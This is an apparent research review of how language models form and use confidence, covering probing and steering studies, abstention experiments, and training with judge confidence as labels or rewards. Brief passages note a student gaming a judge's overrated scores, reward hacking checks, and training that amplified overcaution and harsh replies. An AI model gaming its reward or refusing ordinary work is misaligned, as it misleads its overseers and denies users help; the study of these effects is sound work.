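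The last experiment used *attention blocking*, which stops one position in the text from reading chosen earlier positions. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the final position from reading the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, versus about 10% for a control link. Stopping the final position from directly reading the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as it finishes reading it, store the result at the line break, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

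With the longer original prompt, many grades also depended on positions other than the line break. Hiding the answer from every later position changed about 70% of the grades, and hiding it from all of them except the line break still changed 40%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe retrieval from the line break as the dominant mechanism, but say others may contribute.

The same general pattern appeared on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. In Magistral, however, erasing the signal at the line break made no difference. Information about the model's confidence built up through the reasoning text and was about as easy to read from the end of that text as from the line break, so the model probably had a second copy to use. A judge that writes an analysis before its rating may work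 similarly.

An instruction placed after the answer, such as Hsiao's warning about overconfidence, can only change how the model turns its assessment into a number, because the assessment has already formed at the line break. An instruction placed before the answer could also affect the assessment itself, but Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did not test different wordings.

### A richer signal that is no more accurate

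Gemma's stated confidence appears to reflect more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of those tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence grades. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

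Steering, patching and erasing the activations at the last position before the answer left the grade unchanged. This is further evidence that the grade is not a by-product of writing the answer, because changing the activations that directly produce the answer's first token would otherwise be expected to affect it.

The plain average of the answer's log-probabilities predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Stated confidence contains information that token probabilities lack, but the 10% and 38% refer to variance in the stated confidence, not in correctness. If the extra information is unrelated to correctness, it makes stated confidence a worse measure of it, just as a teacher's mark is a worse measure of content when it also depends on handwriting.

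The grade also varied between runs. Gemma rated each answer twice, once while answering, with the instructions at the start of the prompt, and again when shown the answer later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so one explained only about 40% of the variance in the other. The change in prompt may explain some of the difference. When a reward compares several answers to the same question, variation this large could affect the result as much as a real difference in quality.

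### Models act on their confidence

If a model's confidence forms before anyone asks for it, the model may use it to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 64% right. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right.

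The recalibrated token probability of GPT-4o's original choice predicted whether the model would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 0.77. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models tested, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did.

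The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's confidence while it chose among the five options, to show that confidence affects abstention and isn't just correlated with it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

Yet Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered changed little, from 59.2% when it answered a third of them to 53.7% when it answered nearly all. If confidence had been a good guide to correctness, withholding two answers in three should have removed far more of the errors. A model can rely heavily on its confidence when deciding what to do, even if that confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is right.

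### Standing by an answer and being right

That possibility is the subject of Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The experiment has three steps, each in a separate call to the model:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It sees its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, on the same ten-grade scale.
3. It sees the answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

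The model isn't told about the third step during the first two. A researcher can therefore test whether the confidence from step 2 better predicts if the answer is right or if the model will stand by it. Kumaran ran the experiment on four models answering without reasoning and four reasoning models, with Qwen 3 235B in both groups.

The table shows how well two signals separated right answers from wrong ones in the models without reasoning. The SimpleQA questions here are factual and have four options, while the MMLU-Pro questions cover science and mathematics and have ten. The token probability is the probability the model gave its chosen option, after recalibration.

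| AUROC for correctness | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, token | MMLU-Pro, stated | MMLU-Pro, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Token probability did better in every case. Stated confidence predicted the model's decision in step 3 much better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 over the eight combinations of model and dataset. Token probability predicted the two outcomes about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

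Asking for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a grade gave broadly similar results, with one extreme failure. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 answered "100" in 292 of 296 valid replies, so nearly all of them tied and could not be ranked against each other by confidence.

The standard decision prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o withheld fell from 72% to 35%, but across the models, stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

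### Is it commitment or a shared mistake?

Stated confidence can have a higher AUROC for a model's decisions than for correctness even if it measures only correctness. Suppose a model states 0.8 for half its answers and 0.4 for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. It gives users the answers it rated 0.8 and withholds the others. Its confidence then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1. For correctness the AUROC is only 0.71, because a fifth of the high-rated answers are wrong and two-fifths of the low-rated ones are right. The gap of 0.29 is larger than any that Kumaran reports for the models without reasoning, and it comes entirely from applying a threshold to a calibrated estimate.

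Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it by fitting a line, for each model and dataset, that predicts the stated grade from the token probability. The analysis keeps only the part of the grade that the line does not predict. This remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that stated confidence did not predict had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for withholding.

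Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component of commitment, on top of an estimate of correctness. The subtraction supports a weaker claim, that the extra variation isn't random error in writing down the number, since such error wouldn't predict a decision made in a separate call. But the model might overestimate how likely a particular answer is to be right. That overestimate could both raise its stated confidence and make it stand by the answer, and it would remain after the subtraction despite having nothing to do with correctness. The data don't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that affects both the rating and the decision.

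Under either explanation, a developer who uses stated confidence as a reward has the same problem, because much of the variation in that number reflects something that affects the model's behavior but has little connection with whether the answer is right.

### Evidence from reasoning models and activations

In the reasoning models, too, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.16.

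Stated confidence, however, predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both. Gemini 3 Flash's token probabilities did better than its stated confidence on MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.74 against 0.68) but worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (0.55 against 0.62). As with judges that write an analysis before their verdict, the final token's probability may no longer reflect the model's earlier uncertainty.

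Kumaran also applied linear probes to Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the prompt asking it to decide. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Much of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the model had answered.

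Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.66 would be expected in any model. A model's activations produce its decision, so they should predict it well. Whether an answer is right depends on facts the model may never have learned, and a probe can't recover those from its activations. The more useful finding is that the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation (the cosine similarity of their weights was −0.01), so the internal state that best predicts commitment is not a stronger version of the one that predicts correctness.

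A steering experiment tested whether this state affects behaviour. Kumaran took the activation pattern that separates high from low stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the corresponding pattern for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence with the remaining pattern made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. The pattern specific to token probability also affected whether the model answered, so the model seems to use both patterns when deciding.

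These results fit with those of Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, whose experiments show that a model assesses its answer separately from writing it. The abstention experiments suggest that this assessment is more closely tied to what the model will do next than to whether the answer is correct. The two papers differ in one respect, because the first used the probabilities of words in a free-text answer and the second used the probabilities of listed options. Neither of the two papers measured the probability that a judge replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Kim and Kang's work shows how much such scores can depend on the format and the prompt.

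### What pushes confidence up on wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence when it is wrong. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's reply with the correct one, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and asked for the rating again. The correct answer therefore appeared as the model's own. If the rating tracked correctness, it should have risen. It rose for some questions and barely changed for others, but for a third group the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in the wrong one.

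Zhao and colleagues used this group to trace the source of the inflated ratings. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards high numbers over low ones just before writing its rating, and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to that lean. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of its 527,743 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the lean on two sets of questions. In Llama, the reduction was 74% on both sets. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across datasets.

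The researchers then suppressed the ten most important components while the models rated all their answers, including the correct ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161.

That result suggests that overconfidence was almost eliminated, but it doesn't establish that the ratings got any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right a fifth of the time and states 0.2 for every answer would score almost the same, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Steering the same components instead of suppressing them gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a lower Brier score of 0.146. This second result may be more useful when a reward depends on ranking a student's attempts.

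Like Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers, the experiment does not show whether the models favoured text they were likely to write or believed something false.

### From rating one's own answer to judging another's

Unlike these models, a judge has no answer of its own to defend. None of these four studies tests the hypothesis that a judge's stated confidence also reflects commitment, but their results suggest what to look for.

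The retrieval mechanism probably carries over to a judge. The activation at the line break depends on the text before it, and a judge also reads a question followed by an answer, so it probably forms some assessment by the end of the student's answer, before it reads the request for a probability. That assessment could differ, though, because the prompt wouldn't describe the answer as the judge's own earlier answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues cite evidence that choosing an answer inflates a model's confidence in it, and a judge hasn't chosen the student's answer.

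When a judge writes "True" or "False" and then a confidence, as in Hsiao's prompts, its verdict plays the role that the model's own answer played in the abstention experiments. The confidence might indicate how firmly the judge would stick to that verdict. If the prompt asks only for a probability, the judge doesn't commit to a verdict in writing, but it may still have settled on one internally.

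Suppose a judge marks two attempts at the same problem as correct, with a confidence of 0.95 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If the difference reflects the chance that each attempt is right, training should favour the first. But if both are equally likely to be right and the judge is only less likely to reverse its verdict on the first, GRPO still gives the first more credit, and the student learns to write in ways that make the judge less likely to reverse its verdict.

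A direct test would adapt the three-step experiment. A judge would assess a student's answers to problems with known solutions and give a verdict and a confidence for each. In a separate call, the judge would see its verdict again and decide whether to submit or withhold it. Researchers could then compare how well the stated confidence predicts that decision with how well it predicts whether the verdict is right. They would need several answers to each problem and a measure of token probability taken before the judge writes any analysis. Repeating the test with the verdict attributed to another model would help show whether the judge's confidence depends on having made the verdict itself.

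## Training experiments that use confidence as a label

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B to the same question and gives a probability of 0.8 that A is better. A developer can use the 0.8 as a soft label, or keep only the order and train the student to prefer A. With ten sampled answers, the developer can sort them by confidence and train on pairs from the sorted list. The developer can also use the 0.8 to decide whether to include the pair in the training set.

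A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. With π₀ as the starting model and β as a constant the developer sets, the student's margin is

*h* = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)].

For a soft label *q*, the loss is −*q* log σ(*h*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(−*h*), where σ(*h*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)). This is the cross-entropy from earlier with σ(*h*) as the student's estimate, so it is lowest at *h* = log[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. The target margin is 1.4 for a label of 0.8 and 2.9 for a label of 0.95. A hard label of 1 has no finite target, so training keeps widening the margin until something else stops it. The same formula applies to a reward model trained on the pairs, where *h* is the difference between its two scores.

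A judge that gives 0.95 when it should give 0.8 doubles the margin the student learns. Ranking the answers by score avoids this because general overconfidence doesn't change their order. But ranking discards the size of each difference, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.05. When confidence is used to filter the training pairs, overconfidence lets more wrong pairs through. If the judge overrates a particular kind of answer, such as long ones, the student learns that bias with all of these methods, and filtering may concentrate it.

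### Constitutional AI and extreme labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness:

1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt meant to draw out harmful content.
2. A feedback model sees the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles picked at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful response.
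3. The program turns the feedback model's log-probabilities for (A) and (B) into a soft label.
4. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant on the reward model's scores.

The signal is a token probability, usually from a model that has only been pretrained. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably calibrated on a separate set of questions.

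When the researchers had the feedback model reason step by step first, the reasoning typically stated which response was better, and the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. This is direct evidence for the earlier argument that a token probability read after an analysis comes too late. But it isn't a clean test, because the researchers also switched to a feedback model trained on human preferences for the reasoning version, and that training can make token probabilities extreme by itself.

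They responded by clamping the labels. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so the main results use the narrower range. In the formula above, a label of 99% sets a target difference of 4.6 between the reward model's scores, while a label of 60% sets a target of 0.4. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

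Clamping also removes nearly all the information about confidence. If almost every probability is near 0 or 1, almost every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, which shows what the feedback model chose but not how sure it was. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence against extreme labels than for graded ones. *Constitutional AI* describes the improvement only qualitatively, as better and more varied responses. Over-training remained a problem, and some assistants became too harsh or added stock reassurance to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

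### The RLAIF paper

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether AI labels could fully replace human ones. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their judge, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, was much stronger than their student, the extra-small version. Because the judge tended to favour answers in a particular position, they showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its token probabilities for "1" and "2". They trained a reward model on these soft labels and used it to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

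The baseline was the student before reinforcement learning. For summaries, human raters preferred the student trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the student trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Raters also judged 88% of responses harmless from the student trained on AI labels, 76% from the student trained on human labels, and 64% from the baseline.

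These comparisons show that the labels were useful, but not how much the probabilities contributed. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the best prompts had the judge reason before choosing. If that pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, as in *Constitutional AI*, averaging them across the two orders would give labels near 0, 0.5 or 1, which mostly record whether the judge made the same choice in both orders.

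Agreement with human preferences fell when Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the results, a method that should recover the lost uncertainty. Their agreement measure counts only which answer the judge favoured, so the averaged labels may still have been better calibrated.

More accurate labels improved the student only slightly, if at all. On summaries, the large judge agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and an extra-small judge 62.7%. The student trained on the extra-small judge's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large judge's labels, and the difference was not significant.

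The direct RLAIF variant drops the reward model. The judge grades each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the expected grade, computed from the judge's token probabilities as in G-Eval and rescaled to between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model because it is trained on the student's early answers and can become less accurate as those answers change during training.

On summaries, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for training with a reward model built from the same judge's labels. Direct RLAIF won 60% of comparisons between the two. On helpful dialogue, it beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge was no larger than the student in either task, and in helpful dialogue it was the student's own starting model, so these results don't show what a stronger judge would add.

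### Rankings built from token probabilities

The CRew method in *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by the mean probability of the tokens in its final answer, given the reasoning before it. If a model gives the three tokens of "3/4" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.83, the score is 0.92.

CRew can also score other models' work. On RewardMATH, where each problem comes with one correct and nine wrong solutions (so chance is 10%), Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct one 27% of the time with CRew, 17% with its probability of "Yes" when asked to verify the solution, and 13% with a written grade out of five. The written grades did badly partly because many solutions tied. These grades rated quality, so the test doesn't show how well a stated probability would have done.

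Qwen2.5-7B wrote 30 solutions to each problem, which were graded against an answer key. Right solutions were paired with wrong ones, and the model was trained with DPO on the ten pairs per problem with the largest gap in confidence. The right solution was always the preferred one, so confidence affected only which pairs were used.

Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 71.2% to 75.0% after one round of training, then fell to 71.4% after a second. Training on randomly chosen pairs gave 73.0%, which is ten problems short of the best result, a difference that could be chance. The model's success at picking correct solutions on RewardMATH rose in both rounds, from 27% to 36% to 39%, so in the second round it got better at evaluating solutions even as its own accuracy fell.

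Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF) uses no answer key. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten responses to each question, each starting with a different token. They ranked the responses by the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. They then either trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning with PPO, or trained the model directly on the rankings with DPO.

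The table gives accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and MultiArith) and two multiple-choice sets. The third column gives the accuracy of choosing the answer with the highest confidence out of the ten, without any training.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Most confident of ten | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.5% | 58.6% | 50.7% |
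| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 89.2% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 59.8% |

On arithmetic, the PPO results closely follow those from picking the most confident answer. Training helped where that method helped, and both hurt Qwen on MultiArith, so the student seems to have learned the ranking rule, including its mistakes.

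van Niekerk and colleagues claim better calibration on every task without loss of accuracy, but their own tables don't quite support this. With PPO, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities fell in four of the six rows and rose slightly for Gemma on both arithmetic sets. With DPO, it rose on both multiple-choice sets, from 0.16 to 0.19 and from 0.25 to 0.31.

In another experiment, Gemma became more cautious after training on XSTest, a set of prompts about safety. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses 63% of the time, but the paper's limitations section describes the change as an amplified bias towards overcaution.

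### Filtering and weighting

Du and colleagues tested the effect of keeping only the most confident examples, using solutions that an answer key had already marked correct. They trained Llama3-8B on either the most or the least confident solution to each problem. The least confident solutions gave clearly better results, whichever of three models supplied the confidence. They suggest that these solutions are more varied. Because every solution was correct, the experiment doesn't measure how well confidence removes errors, but it does show that keeping only the most confident examples can make training less effective even when there are no errors to remove.

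Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, compared filtering with weighting. Their labeller, a small model trained on human preferences to score answers, was weaker than the student. It gave a probability *q* that its preferred answer was better, and they multiplied the pair's DPO loss by 2*q* − 1. A pair with *q* = 0.95 got a weight of 0.9, and one with *q* = 0.55 got 0.1.

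They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained student's response above its starting model's. Over six combinations of student and dataset, the rate averaged 68.5% when they kept the most confident 30% of pairs, 67.5% when they kept 40%, and 72.3% when they weighted all the pairs. More than half of weighting's advantage over the 30% filter comes from one combination, in which the filter reached 58.7% and weighting reached 70.8%. Without that combination, the advantage is about two points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

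Afzali and colleagues' method also outperforms an earlier one that uses a small model's labels without weighting them. Better labels may explain much of that gain, because the earlier method's labellers agreed with human preferences only about 52% of the time on the combined dataset, compared with about 63% for the newer method's labellers.

Weighting also works with reinforcement learning. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) multiplies each update by a judge's confidence and two measures of the question's quality, with a floor of 0.1 so that uncertain judgments keep some influence. If a judge gave 0.95 to nearly everything, confidence weights would be almost equal, and a filter would have little basis for separating judgments.

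A developer can instead filter by consistency, which doesn't require a probability. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which it chose the same answer both times. After a first round of DPO on 89 pairs, a small student model had an 83% win rate against its starting version, counting ties as half, but in only 24 comparisons. This kind of filter removes choices that depend on position but keeps any bias that holds in both orders, such as a preference for long answers.

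### Do the probabilities themselves help?

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, list three ways to get a soft label from a judge but don't compare them: repeat the question and average the verdicts, ask for a number, or read the token probabilities. A brief literature search found no experiment that compares the same student trained on hard labels, soft labels from token probabilities, and soft labels from stated confidence, though one may exist.

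The closest experiment is in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which labelled the same pairs with a judge's verdicts, a probe on the judge's activations, and reference labels, then trained a small student on each set of labels with DPO. The probe's labels worked better than the verdicts, but the gain vanished on length-neutral datasets, which suggests that the probe helped mainly by correcting the judge's length bias.

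Soft labels may train a better student than hard ones even if the confidence values themselves don't help, because any softening limits the margin the student learns. In *RED-CT* (2024), small text classifiers learned better from a language model's labels when the labels were soft. The researchers passed each token probability through the function σ above, which turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, so on that description no label from the model could exceed 0.73. As with the clamped labels in *Constitutional AI*, the benefit may have come from avoiding extremes. To separate the effect of confidence from that of softening, an experiment would need a control that always gives the judge's preferred answer the same label, such as 0.7.

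Kim and colleagues' own method, DPO-PRO, softens labels according to how uncertain they are. When the student already favours answer A, it lowers the label *q* by √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)), where ρ sets the strength. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.8 becomes 0.67, but 0.99 only becomes 0.96. The method therefore gives more protection against uncertain labels than against wrong labels that the judge gives with high confidence.

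The benchmark test of DPO-PRO didn't cover confident mistakes either. It simulated noise by mixing each label with its opposite, which turned a label of 0.95 into 0.68 at the lower noise level and 0.41 at the higher one. DPO-PRO won fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO at the lower level (33–35% against 36%) and slightly more at the higher level (28–29% against 27%). An overconfident judge would instead produce wrong labels close to 0 or 1.

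## Training experiments that use confidence as a reward

A student can get a higher reward by writing more of the answers that the judge overrates, so a rise in the judge's scores is weak evidence that the student's answers have improved. An experiment needs an independent check of those answers. It also needs a comparison run with a meaningless reward, because some models improve under almost any reward.

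Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO in four runs that used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward. They checked each answer against an answer key, but only one run used the result as the reward.

### From the judge's readout to a reward

The main judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that FuturixAI, Agnihotri and Kapoor's employer, built from Qwen3.8-27B. The judge receives a problem and the student's solution, but not the reference answer. It is asked a multiple-choice question about whether the student's final answer is correct. Instead of writing text, it uses a trained readout that FuturixAI added, which takes the model's last internal activations and outputs a probability for each option.

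The program runs each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averages the results to offset position bias. If "correct" gets 0.86 in one order and 0.94 in the other, the average is 0.90.

Recalibration then turns this average *p* into the reward

*r* = σ(*a* log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *b*),

where *a* stretches or squeezes the log-odds and *b* shifts them. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two numbers on the 1,024 marked answers mentioned earlier. (Their abstract mentions about a hundred labels, which was enough in their tests on fixed datasets.) For the trained readout, *a* was 1.04 and *b* was −0.56, so 0.90 becomes 0.85.

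The comparison judge is the original Qwen3.8-27B. It uses the same prompt, order averaging and fitting procedure, but its score comes from the token probabilities of the option letters. Its fitted values were 0.72 and −0.80, which turn a score of 0.90 into 0.69. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a new readout on the original model, it still did worse than one on the company's version, so the company's training seems to have improved the model's internal activations, not just the way its score is read.

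The table gives results on MATH500 after 100 steps, with four attempts per problem.

| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in four attempts | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | 85.2% | 837 |
| Random (a coin toss) | 72.8% | 85.8% | 863 |
| Token-probability judge | 75.5% | 88.4% | 856 |
| Trained-readout judge | 76.8% | 88.4% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% | 1,049 |

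The trained-readout judge beat the random reward by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.1. It was 0.1 points behind the answer key, with an interval from 1.8 points behind to 1.5 ahead. On this dataset, the judge trained the student about as well as the answer key did, although it had no access to the key.

Answers also got longer in the answer-key run, so the length alone doesn't show that the student was trying to impress the judge. The student solved 31 problems that the starting model had failed in all four attempts, and failed 15 that the starting model had solved. With the random reward, it newly solved 25 and failed 22 that the starting model had solved, which is close to what chance would produce.

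### Better calibration without a clearly better student

The student trained with the trained-readout judge finished 1.3 points ahead of the one trained with the token-probability judge, but the experiment doesn't establish which judge trains a better student. The interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 (*p* = 0.16), and it leaves out variation between training runs because each reward was used in only one run. Scoring the same student twice also gave different results, 74.85% and 73.90%, because the software that generates the answers isn't fully repeatable.

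The judges' scores differed more clearly. Each judge scored 25,600 answers during its own run:

| On the student's own answers | Token-probability judge | Trained-readout judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.141 | 0.074 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.077 |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Mean score minus accuracy, over training | −0.09 to −0.13 | −0.04 to −0.06 |

Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small effect on the student to the 57% of groups in which the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately can't help in those groups. In the other groups, where it can help, the trained-readout judge ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the token-probability judge did. When only one of the eight answers was right, the trained-readout judge gave it the top score 59% of the time and the token-probability judge 52%, compared with 12.5% for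 guessing.

The kind of miscalibration also matters. Both judges' scores were too low on average, and the last row of the table accounts for most of each judge's ECE. If a judge underestimates all the answers to a problem equally, the error cancels out in GRPO, but if it mainly underestimates right answers, the reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks. Halving the ECE therefore doesn't halve the error in what the student learns, and the small difference in AUROC is probably a better guide to how much the student could gain.

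### Hard problems and code

To test problems where an answer key gives little guidance, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new students for 50 training steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight attempts. They added partial credit by asking the judge which step of a solution contained the first error. This credit, the progress score, is the expected share of steps before that error. If the judge gives a five-step solution a 0.7 probability of a first error in step 4, 0.2 of one in step 2, and 0.1 of no error, the score is 0.7 × 3/5 + 0.2 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.56.

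The reward is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5 × progress, where *r* is the recalibrated probability that the final answer is correct. If *r* is 0.2 in the example, the reward is 0.42.

The judge was better than random selection at identifying steps that hurt the student's chances. When the student restarted 800 failed solutions, it succeeded 13.3% of the time from just before the flagged step, but only 6.9% of the time when the restart included that step. For a randomly chosen step, the success rates were similar, at 9.1% without the step and 9.7% with it.

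Training with the judge's scores alone raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1%. Training with the answer key raised it to 75.3%, and training with the answer key plus partial credit for failed attempts raised it to 75.7%. The differences between the three trained students are within the noise, but the student trained on the judge's scores also did worse on the training problems, which suggests a real shortfall.

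The judge's probabilities were too high on these problems, averaging 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. The judge also gave a third of the right answers a probability below 0.5. Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas an answer key would give 1 and 0. Partial credit is meant to give failed attempts some reward, which narrows this gap, but the judge narrows it further by undervaluing right answers.

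Agnihotri and Kapoor trained no student to program, so the earlier figure for code, 74% right among answers the judge scored above 0.9, comes from fixed answers. They suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can't detect the unusual input that makes a program fail. The curve fitted on mathematics left an ECE of 0.142 on code, and refitting on 100 marked coding answers lowered it to 0.090. The curve for the token-probability judge transferred worse, increasing ECE in all four other subjects tested.

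Neither experiment showed any sign of reward hacking. In the main run, the average reward never exceeded the student's accuracy. On the hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge scored as correct stayed at 9–10%.

A company produced these results by testing its own model on one small student, only in mathematics and with one run per reward. The judge and the student both belong to the Qwen family. The MATH problems and their solutions are public, so the judge may have learned some of the answers beforehand. If so, its success is weaker evidence that it would work on problems nobody has solved. Confidence in this study was read from probabilities inside the judge, and no model stated its confidence in words, so the results are not evidence about a written confidence such as "0.9".

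### Why Qwen models need a random-reward control

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. A developer who tested a new judge without comparing it to random rewards might have credited the judge with about 21 points that random rewards also produced. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

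A random reward says nothing about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something already in the model or the training procedure. *Checking the Checkers* compares three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. This limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.
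- **Model strength.** The effect of clipping may be too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

The prompt can contribute too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changes in prompt format substantially shift the starting accuracy of Qwen's mathematics models, so training may partly correct a low starting accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and trained OLMo-2 on coin-toss rewards. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained instructions to solve a mathematics problem. An instruction can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

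The random control in Agnihotri and Kapoor's study gained only 0.65 points, so these effects can't explain most of their result. The control has to use the same model, prompt and settings as the main run, because the size of these effects depends on all of them.

### Rewards from the student's own confidence

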